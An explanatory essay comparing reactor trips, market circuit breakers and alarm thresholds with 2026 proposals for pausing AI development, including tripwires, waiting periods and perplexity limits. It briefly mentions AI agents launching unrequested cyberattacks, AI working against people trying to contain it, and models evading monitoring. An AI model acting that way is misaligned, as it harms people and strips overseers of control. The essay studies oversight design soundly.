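# Reactor trips, trading halts and other automatic stops as models for AI pause triggers

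## What an automatic stop has to specify

An automatic stop is a rule that halts an activity when a measured quantity crosses a preset threshold. A nuclear reactor's scram, or trip, is a sudden shutdown, usually by quickly inserting control rods into the core. *Scram* (2007), a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers both automatic shutdowns and those an operator starts. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which suspend trading after prices fall by a set percentage. Health agencies, biology laboratories and drilling rigs use looser versions, in which a committee, or sometimes one worker, judges whether things have gone too far.

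The idea of an automatic stop has now come up for artificial intelligence, because AI systems already do a good part of the work of building AI systems. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic call it recursive self-improvement when a system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. They write that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A pause trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that is meant to slow or stop AI development once it is met, and it needs the same parts as any other stopping rule.

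### Why fix the rule beforehand

People judge badly when they are close to finishing something. Pilots call this get-there-itis. Sabrina Woods, a human factors analyst at the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the formal name, plan continuation error, in the agency's *Just a Bit Biased* (2024, first published in 2020). It is an unconscious pull to continue with the original plan even though conditions have changed, and it gets stronger as the destination gets nearer. The money, time and emotion already invested in the trip add to the pull but don't reduce the hazard.

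Woods describes a private pilot, not qualified to fly on instruments, who was anxious to get home with his son from a remote lake in Alaska. His route crossed mountains. Flight Service told him that bad weather was moving in, and he took off to outrun it. Searchers found the wreck several weeks later, a few miles from the lake, with no survivors. The pilot had the information he needed before he left. A personal rule about the weather he would not fly in, set earlier when he was under no pressure to get home, might have kept him from taking off.

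People often break rules that tell them to stop. Airlines require an approach to be stable (roughly, at the right speed, on the right path and with the aircraft set up for landing) by a certain height. If it isn't, the crew should go around, which means abandoning the approach and climbing away. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that crews do this in about 3% of unstable approaches. Pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic, and managers mostly did nothing about the noncompliance.

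Blajev and Curtis think that 3% is far too low, and estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. The estimate is shaky because it takes a finding about runway excursions, where an aircraft leaves the runway (a go-around would have avoided 83% of them), and applies it to every accident during approach and landing. Going around also carries risks. Flight crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits, in one go-around out of ten. Some of the crews who landed anyway may therefore have chosen the safer course, though it is unlikely that all 97% did. The study suggests that automated alerts, which would take some of the judgement away from the crew, could be the single most effective improvement.

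Time is another reason to decide early. If pressure in a vessel can go from normal to rupture in two minutes, there is no time to meet and decide whether to shut it down. Precautions can also be slow to build. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that an AI developer may need to know where the line is long before reaching it in order to have the safeguards ready. Deciding early means deciding with less knowledge, and Karnofsky describes the lines drawn so far as educated guesses that their makers expect to revise.

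### The parts of a stopping rule

The first edition of IEC 61511-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for automatic shutdown systems in chemical and other process plants, lists more than two dozen things that designers must write down before they build one (IEC 2003). Much of the list concerns valves and software, but the rest would apply to almost any stopping rule.

Every rule needs a trigger quantity to measure, such as neutron flux in a reactor, the fall of a share index, or a model's score on a test. This quantity is usually a proxy for the danger, and it can be a poor one. In just over half of the landing excursions that Blajev and Curtis discuss, the approach was fully stable and instability began only during the landing, so a crew that followed the approach rule exactly would have had no warning from it.

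An automatic stop also needs a threshold, the value at which it fires. Reactor engineers set it well short of the safety limit, the value the plant must not exceed if its protective barriers are to hold. US regulations, quoted in an NRC document on reactor protection, require settings at which automatic action will correct the abnormal situation before the plant exceeds that limit. The safety analysis assumes that protective action begins at a lower value, the analytical limit. The instrument acts at a still more cautious value, the trip setpoint, to allow for measurement error.

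An automatic stop has to specify who or what takes the reading, and it matters what else that person or instrument does. Suppose one thermometer both controls a heater and triggers the emergency shutdown. If it sticks at a low reading, the heater keeps running and the shutdown never happens. The IEC standard therefore forbids sharing a device where its failure would cause the emergency it is meant to detect, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The same concern arises when the people who profit from an activity also take the readings that could stop it.

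Designers also have to define "stop" by specifying the safe state each shutdown leads to and how fast the plant must reach it. They have to check for states that are safe individually but dangerous in combination, such as several units venting into one flare system at the same time. Some activities have no safe state that is easy to reach. An airliner on approach, for example, cannot stop and can only switch to another manoeuvre.

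A rule also has to specify who may override it. Engineers call deliberately blocking a safety function a bypass, and plants sometimes have good reason to use one, such as testing a sensor without shutting everything down. The IEC asks for written requirements on bypasses, including how they will be cleared afterwards, and suggests an alarm that sounds for as long as a bypass is in place. It also asks for a manual control, such as an emergency button, that works independently of the automatic logic, so that a person can stop the plant even when the instruments show no problem.

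Finally, an automatic stop has to specify its restart criteria, the conditions for resuming. By default, a plant built to the IEC standard stays in its safe state until someone initiates a reset, even if the readings have returned to normal. A trading halt usually ends at a set time, whether or not the market has calmed.

Designers accept from the start that some stops will fire when nothing is wrong, and they must also state a maximum allowable rate for these spurious trips.

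### False alarms and missed dangers

A stopping rule can fire when there is no danger (a false alarm) or fail to fire when there is (a missed danger). For a given instrument, moving the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely.

Take an invented case. A railway closes a tunnel whenever a gauge on a nearby river passes a set height. The company has records of 100 storms, and the tunnel flooded in 10 of them. This is how three possible thresholds would have done:

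| Close the tunnel at | Floods caught | Floods missed | Needless closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 10 | 0 | 36 |
| 3 metres | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 metres | 5 | 5 | 1 |

No row is best in both columns, because some harmless storms raise the river higher than some dangerous ones do. A better gauge, or a second measurement such as rainfall, could improve both columns at once, which moving the threshold cannot do.

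*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2016), a review first published in 2000, illustrates the same tradeoff with mammography. If radiologists call for follow-up whenever they estimate the chance of cancer at 5% or more, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they might catch 95 cancers and flag 50 healthy women. Choosing between these thresholds requires weighing the harm of missed cancers against the harm of false alarms, which reading X-rays more accurately cannot settle.

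The railway can at least calculate which threshold is best. With the same river and gauge, the answer depends on how much worse a missed flood is than a needless closure. Suppose a needless closure counts as a loss of 1 unit. If a missed flood counts as 10, closing at 2, 3 or 4 metres gives a total loss of 36, 29 or 51 units over the 100 storms, so 3 metres is best. If a missed flood counts as 20, the totals are 36, 49 and 101, so 2 metres is best. The best threshold is 4 metres if a missed flood counts as only 2.

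The general rule is short. Let *p* be the chance that danger is present, given the reading, and let *M* be the cost of a missed danger and *F* the cost of a false alarm, each measured against having decided correctly. Stopping is the better bet when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is to say when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the stop should trigger when the chance of real danger reaches one in eleven. This threshold is easy to calculate, but the inputs are often hard to estimate. People who agree about every reading can still want very different thresholds because they disagree about *M*, how bad a miss would be. For a disaster that has never happened, there are no recorded losses from which to estimate *M*.

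### When the danger is rare

Suppose floods become ten times rarer, occurring in 10 of every 1,000 storms, while the gauge stays as accurate as before and a missed flood still costs 20 units. Closing at 2 metres is no longer the best policy, because it now brings 396 needless closures. Of the three thresholds, 4 metres now has the lowest total cost, even though the railway misses half the floods at that level. Swets and colleagues state the general rule that the best threshold becomes stricter as the condition becomes less likely.

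Rarity also means that even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 readings is dangerous, and the detector misses 1% of dangerous readings and gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 readings, 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also gives 999 false alarms on the 99,900 harmless readings, so 999 of its 1,098 alarms, or about ten in every eleven, are false. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would still leave about half the alarms false.

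*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) examines this problem in cars. Collisions are so rare that even a warning system with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no crash is coming, and drivers dislike that.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety systems tend to set thresholds very low to miss as little as possible. Operators who hear one false alarm after another trust the system less, respond more slowly and respond less often, which researchers call the cry wolf phenomenon. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* recounts a case from April 2016, when three fishermen drowned off the coast of Scotland after their boat flooded. The crew had switched off the flood alarm because it had woken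 them so often for nothing.

Each false alarm makes people a little more likely to ignore or disable the next one, so the harm from a false alarm grows as they accumulate, although it is a fixed number in the formula. Plants try to limit false alarms, for example by requiring several sensors to agree before a trip.

### Automatic and discretionary stops

Exchanges use both automatic and discretionary stops. *Stock market circuit breakers*, Subrahmanyam's review for the UK government's Foresight project, describes circuit breakers as halts of a predetermined length, usually triggered when prices cross a preset boundary. In a discretionary halt, exchange officials decide to stop trading, and they can act on information that prices don't yet reflect, such as a severe imbalance between buy and sell orders or important news that is about to come out.

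In *Why can't I trade?*, Marshall, Rogers and Zechman (2018) studied how US exchanges used their discretion over trading halts between 2012 and 2015, when 97% of trading days saw five or more halts in individual stocks. According to Zechman, the halts reflected the preferences of the exchanges' constituents, and not simply stated aims such as limiting excess volatility. A fixed trigger is harder to influence in the moment, but everyone can anticipate it, and traders may rush to sell before it fires.

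"Automatic" can describe two separate steps, determining that a limit has been crossed and carrying out the stop. In a reactor trip, equipment can do both. In an aircraft go-around, written criteria set the limit, but a pilot still has to push the throttles forward, and in 97% of the cases that call for a go-around, the pilot doesn't.

### Graduated levels and rates of change

Swets and colleagues note that when several responses are available, a decision-maker can set two or three thresholds at once and match the action to the strength of the evidence. Under the New York Stock Exchange rules that Subrahmanyam describes, which have since been replaced, a 10% fall could halt trading for up to an hour, a 20% fall could halt it for longer, and a 30% fall ended trading for the day. Graduated levels make the early stops less disruptive, so people can set the first threshold low, but they also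 create more thresholds to dispute.

The rule can also depend on how fast a quantity is changing rather than on its level. A fixed-temperature heat detector responds at a set temperature, while a rate-of-rise detector, as the U.S. Fire Administration's *Fire Alarms & Detection* (2012) describes it, responds to a rapid increase. Speed matters because instruments lag. Suppose a thermometer runs five minutes behind the room and triggers an alarm at 100 degrees. A room warming by 1 degree a minute will be at 105 degrees when the alarm sounds, and one warming by 10 degrees a minute will be at 150.

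A rate trigger has the opposite weakness: a fire that builds slowly enough may never set it off. Some detectors avoid this mechanically. The U.S. Fire Administration describes one with a metal casing that heats quickly around inner struts that heat slowly. When the air warms by about 40°F (22°C) a minute or less, the struts heat up along with the casing, and the contacts close almost exactly at the rated temperature. In a fast fire, the casing expands before the struts do, which closes the contacts sooner and makes up for most of the lag.

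Rates are also harder to measure than levels, because a rate requires two readings and each can be wrong. If a gauge may be off by 1 degree either way, two readings taken a minute apart can give a rate that is wrong by 2 degrees a minute. Taking the readings ten minutes apart cuts that error to a tenth, but uses up ten minutes of the warning time.

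## The pause triggers proposed for AI development

Some proposals set a level of capability at which AI development should stop, and others try to limit how fast capability grows. None of the main proposals is a complete stopping rule. Most leave out either a numerical limit or the person who decides when a company has reached it.

### Tripwires

AI companies' first pause triggers were if-then commitments, which date from late 2023. In the general form Karnofsky gives, if a model has capability X (the tripwire), the company must have safeguards Y in place and will delay deployment or development if necessary. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published frameworks of this kind, without explaining how they chose their tripwires.

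Karnofsky proposed two conditions for a capability to qualify as a trigger. The safeguards against it must be hard to build, and going without them must carry a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. One of his six candidates is the ability to advise a nonexpert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. Another is the ability to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, which is the subject of most of the 2026 proposals.

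The companies' early tests were easy, such as checking whether a model could answer questions about weapons. A model that fails an easy test is probably harmless, but passing is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore wants each tripwire to come with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. For the weapons tripwire, the model might have to coach an amateur through an entire safe task that is equally difficult. If it succeeds, no better test is left to run, and under his proposal the company will already have decided to act as though the model may well have the dangerous capability.

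As a stopping rule, the if-then commitment has a trigger quantity, a rough threshold and a restart criterion, which is that the safeguards exist, but it has no enforcer. Karnofsky sets enforcement, transparency and accountability aside, and under a voluntary policy the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### A pause that depends on the other labs

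*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Favaro and Clark, asks for the option to pause AI development, but not for an immediate pause. Favaro and Clark want several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others have stopped. They expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. That condition depends on what competitors do, and the essay gives no level of capability or danger at which developers should stop.

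They give more attention to verification and acknowledge how hard it is. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many other uses, and a lab that secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can learn to check on each other, but add that such verification regimes took decades to build.

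The essay does contain some numbers a trigger could use. In May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It would also make a poor trigger because engineers could change it by writing longer or shorter programs.

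A few months later, the company suggested better candidates for triggers in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how Anthropic divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. When a measure can rise that much in six months, a developer has little time to act between the warning level and the level at which it must stop.

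METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI systems, also studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose where they relied on redacted material. But a rival lab deciding whether to stop "under the same conditions" would have to rely on METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence, and METR reports considerable uncertainty about what the evidence means.

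### The waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. The second is an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators inside each company with the same access as an employee, coordination among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

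On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic is trying out a version with a shorter wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment: for the first 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security research immediately. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

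This rule is unusual because it involves no measurement of danger. The pause starts when a training run ends and lasts for a set time, much like a trading halt. Nobody has to show that the new model is safe before using it to help develop its successor. The commitment doesn't define how large an advance must be to count, who judges that, or whether the rule covers unfinished versions of the model that researchers could use during training.

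A waiting period may not slow AI development much either. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the rule through a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had written in September of gaining "an extra year or two". The exact figures depend on the forecasting model, but the reason for the short delays seems right. Research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

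Häggström, who thinks the race should stop, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will come between the take-off of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, before allowing for the work that older models do in the meantime. In Amodei's defence, he calls the wait a "first small step" and an experiment.

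Anthropic also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, pretraining of the next model, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of text, moved from November to January at the earliest. The company wants the time to protect its models against theft and to improve alignment. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay. No preset trigger did either, so it resembles the discretionary halts that exchange officials call. A separate pause on the general release of new frontier models will last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve, which is a restart criterion of sorts.

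Another of Amodei's five principles comes closer to a true pause trigger. In Parekh's summary, capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of any model whose safety and security had not kept up with its abilities. Government testers or licensed third parties would have the power to block both releases and internal training, so the framework has an adjudicator, which most proposals lack. Amodei describes the whole framework as an early outline.

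### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI wants to limit how capable AI becomes. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He wrote this three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In November, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed something to measure. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want safeguards in place before each increase in capability, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

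Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and let *N* be the number of tokens. Then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Researchers therefore also call the loss log-perplexity. A model that was certain of every token, and right, would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. One that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Good prediction also allows compression, because a program can store the expected tokens in very few bits.

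Pachocki favors perplexity as a measure because he thinks most of what AI companies do harnesses an intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. If he is right, perplexity should show general progress even when nobody knows which new ability to test for. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as log-perplexity enters a window of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit to not crossing common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until the ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning.

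So the stop would end with a safety achievement, which is a much better restart criterion than a date. The threshold has a weaker basis, because it comes from extrapolating a curve and not from any known danger. Pachocki also leaves the industry to decide the first limit.

Faster progress complicates matters further by shortening the time a developer would take to cross Pachocki's window. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these data. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The window is 0.02 wide, so a developer would have taken about 11 months to cross it at the old rate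 and would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

Perplexity also doesn't measure ability relative to people, which is how Altman and Brockman want to set limits. A model's score for predicting OpenAI's code doesn't measure how it compares with a person at anything else.

### The dispute over perplexity

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve in return. He mainly objects that this measure leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

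The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports figures based on Anthropic's composite score for general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) describes the same problem in GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were roughly equal although their scores differed by 22 points. This looks like the most damaging objection to a loss limit, since it holds even if nobody cheats. Pachocki himself had listed progress outside pretraining as a difficulty.

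Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build still smarter AI despite the limit on pre-training perplexity.

Companies could also cheat. Kaplan argues that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example, a capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to the first Z in the test text, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would easily spot this, but detecting subtler tricks would require reading the training code and data. Some changes, such as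 training a model to predict several tokens at once, might be either honest research or evasion.

Kaplan also worries that if only pretraining has a limit, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

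Davidmanheim raises a narrower problem about units. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56, and only one appears to be inside Pachocki's window. Developers could easily fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a test set for all the companies to share.

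A harder problem is that researchers would keep finding better training methods during the stop, which they could not use at full scale. If the limit then rose, or a company broke it, capability could jump most of the way back to the old trend, and a thief could use the methods immediately. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates one, including a waiting period. They still favour the perplexity limit, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates it, and note that Pachocki names no adjudicator.

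Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one. But each has measurement error, and someone would have to decide in advance what happens when only one of them crosses its threshold for a pause.

### Borrowing from reactors and exchanges

Gould and Bostock quote Amodei himself comparing the waiting period to part of a reactor, "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Operators move control rods in and out to adjust a reactor's power in normal running, and drop them all in for a scram. Amodei is referring to the everyday use. He wants the loop to continue more slowly, and his proposal borrows nothing from the systems that determine when a reactor trips. He models his evaluators on banking, where supervisors sometimes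 work alongside a bank's own staff.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, borrows more directly, though for a different purpose. The paper covers what to do once AI systems are already operating outside anyone's control. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI works against the people trying to contain it, from accidental ones, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for anyone to supervise. For accidental incidents, he proposes circuit breakers "analogous to SEC [US Securities and Exchange Commission] market halts or nuclear SCRAM systems". The mildest are automated kill switches and checkpoints that require a human. The next levels are emergency shutdowns by regulators and then shutdowns across several countries.

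He takes three features from the precedents: people install the stop beforehand, it fires automatically, and it resets quickly. He thinks this design suits accidents because the trouble ends once someone breaks the link between the systems. An adversary would adapt to a fixed response, so for attacks he prefers measures that officials deliberately authorise and escalate. He also insists that responders remove the threat before they lift any containment, because otherwise they would face the same threat again.

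The paper doesn't cover detection, so it leaves out the trigger quantity and the threshold, which are most of what a reactor's protection system is for. Gruetzemacher doesn't present circuit breakers as a way to pause AI development, and he argues for them partly on the grounds that they are politically easier than a pause.

### Enforcement, antitrust and self-interest

All the stops now in force are voluntary. Anthropic can end its waiting period whenever it likes, and a company that has promised to respect a limit may find a reason not to when a rival is about to pass it. Amodei proposes legislation to address this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two of his conditions: federal law should mostly be a floor that states can build on, and obeying it should not protect a company from liability for harm.

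A private agreement could also raise problems under US antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A pact among AI companies to hold back their best products could look like such an agreement, however good its purpose. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Each company could instead adopt the same limit on its own, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan. But such promises are easy to drop, and a court might still suspect that the companies had made an agreement. A law that makes every company wait avoids the antitrust problem because the companies do not need to agree with each other.

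A pause that keeps every lab at its current level also preserves their ranking, which favors the labs in the lead. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic called for a pause just as it prepared to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes the same timing.

The suspicion is reasonable, but it fits some of the proposals better than others. A cap on every lab would protect whichever one is ahead. A wait that only Anthropic observes puts it at a disadvantage, and so does a six-week delay when, as Amodei notes, the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. However, Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected much harm to its business. Technical details can also favor one company over another. If regulators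 counted perplexity per token, an Anthropic model would reach the limit before an equally capable OpenAI model.

Other critics think the companies are asking for far too little. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example requires it to stay near the front, which pushes everyone else to go faster. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, rejects Amodei's view that a pause is "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, work would resume as slowly as the US could manage without losing. His plan includes a condition for restarting but needs no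 trigger for the pause, because he thinks the reasons to stop already exist.

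## How a reactor's trip setpoint is calculated

To calculate a trip setpoint, nuclear engineers start from the damage they want to prevent and work back to the instrument reading that should trigger a trip, allowing for slow equipment and inaccurate measurements. Pachocki instead found his perplexity window by extending a curve.

### From the safety limit to the analytical limit

Section 50.36 of the US federal regulations on energy requires a reactor's owner to set trips early enough to keep the reactor within its safety limits (eCFR's *Technical specifications* gives the current text). These limits protect the barriers that hold in the radioactivity, such as the metal tubes around the fuel. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit anyway, its owner must shut it down and cannot restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees. The section dates from 1968 and contains no number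 or formula for the setting, so the owner must work out how to meet the requirement.

Plants have only a few safety limits, and sensors often can't measure the limited quantities directly, so the reactor often trips on a different variable. An anonymous commenter in NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021) describes how analysts connect the two. For a possible accident, they assume that protective action begins when a measured variable, such as coolant temperature, reaches a chosen value, called the analytical limit. They allow time for the action to take effect, calculate the most extreme value each variable reaches, and compare those values with the safety limits. If any value passes a safety limit, the action has to begin sooner.

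The calculation accounts for response time before instrument accuracy. Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012) sets out the reactor vendor's method for its mPower design. The analytical limits in that method already allow for process delays, instrument response time and the time the control rods take to insert. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a draft guide that the agency never finalised, also mentions the delay in the line leading to the sensor and the time a large valve needs to operate.

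Suppose power can rise by at most 4 percentage points a second in the worst accident, and 1.5 seconds pass between power crossing the analytical limit and the rods stopping the rise. Power can then exceed that limit by up to 6 points. If the fuel can withstand 124% of full power, the analytical limit can be no higher than 118%.

Even an accurate instrument won't protect a reactor if the accident analysis is wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, describes such a case in *The Race to Resolve the Boiling Water Reactor Safety Limit Problem*. General Electric's computer models of one type of accident predicted that high water level would trip the turbine before anything else shut the reactor down. A newer model predicted that low pressure would close the main steam valves first, and in that sequence the reactor could violate a safety limit.

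### Allowing for error

In an accident, an instrument will trip at a value slightly different from its setpoint. Engineers cannot know that value exactly, because every test of the instrument has its own errors, so they can only estimate how far from the setpoint it is likely to be.

They sort the errors into two kinds. A bias always pushes the reading the same way, while a random error can push it either way. For a variable that is dangerous when it rises,

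limiting trip setpoint = analytical limit − total uncertainty

total uncertainty = √(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *e*ₙ²) + *b*

where the *e*'s are the independent random errors and *b* is the sum of the biases that would delay the trip. For a variable that is dangerous when it falls, such as water level, engineers add the total uncertainty to the analytical limit instead.

Suppose the analytical limit is 118% of full power, the random errors are 4, 3 and 2 percentage points, and there is a bias of 1 point. The square root of the sum of the squared random errors is √(16 + 9 + 4), or about 5.4 points. Adding the bias gives 6.4 points, and subtracting that from the analytical limit gives a limiting trip setpoint of about 111.6%.

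Adding all four errors directly would give 10 points and a setpoint of 108%. The square-root rule gives a smaller total because independent errors are unlikely to all be near their worst in the same direction at once. The rule doesn't work for errors that share a cause. If heat in the instrument room produces both the 4-point and the 3-point error, they will tend to occur together. Babcock & Wilcox adds such errors first and treats the sum as a single error. The random part is then √(7² + 2²), or 7.3, and the limiting setpoint falls to 109.7%.

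Squaring also means that small errors have almost no effect on the result. The company ignores any random error less than a tenth the size of another in the same device, which changes the combined figure by at most half a percent.

### The 95/95 criterion

Random errors rarely have a firm maximum, so the 4 points in the example can't be the largest possible error. The NRC's current guidance is Regulatory Guide 1.105, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), which endorses ISA 67.04.01, a standard from the International Society of Automation. The 2018 edition requires each random error figure to bound the real error with 95% probability at 95% confidence.

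The first 95 is the percentage of errors that the figure must cover. The second is how confident, in percent, engineers must be that it does. They can't be certain because they estimate errors from a limited number of measurements, which may by chance make an instrument look more accurate than it is.

Engineers need a wider margin when they have fewer measurements. If errors follow a bell curve and engineers know its standard deviation exactly, 1.96 standard deviations in each direction cover 95% of them. If they have only 100 measurements, the multiplier in standard statistical tables is about 2.2, applied to the standard deviation of the sample. With ten, it is about 3.4.

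Sometimes there isn't enough data even for that. Engineers then choose a bounding estimate, a value meant to be at least as large as the error they need to cover. They document their reasons and enter the estimate into the calculation as if it met the 95/95 criterion. This is sensible, but it can make the final figure look more statistical than it is. According to a comment that the NRC accepted, a lack of data isn't expected under the standard for drift or for the instrument's basic accuracy.

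NRC staff say the criterion comes from a rule on storing nuclear fuel. They don't mention weighing a missed accident against a needless shutdown, which the formula for the best threshold requires. They apply the criterion to each instrument channel separately and rely on redundant channels for further protection.

The industry and the NRC have also disagreed about what the criterion implies. If 95% of errors fall inside the band, half of the remaining 5% fall on the safe side. The NRC therefore reasoned in its 2014 draft that a channel set exactly at the limiting setpoint has at most a 2.5% chance of tripping beyond the analytical limit because of measurement error. That figure doesn't include the chance that the equipment fails.

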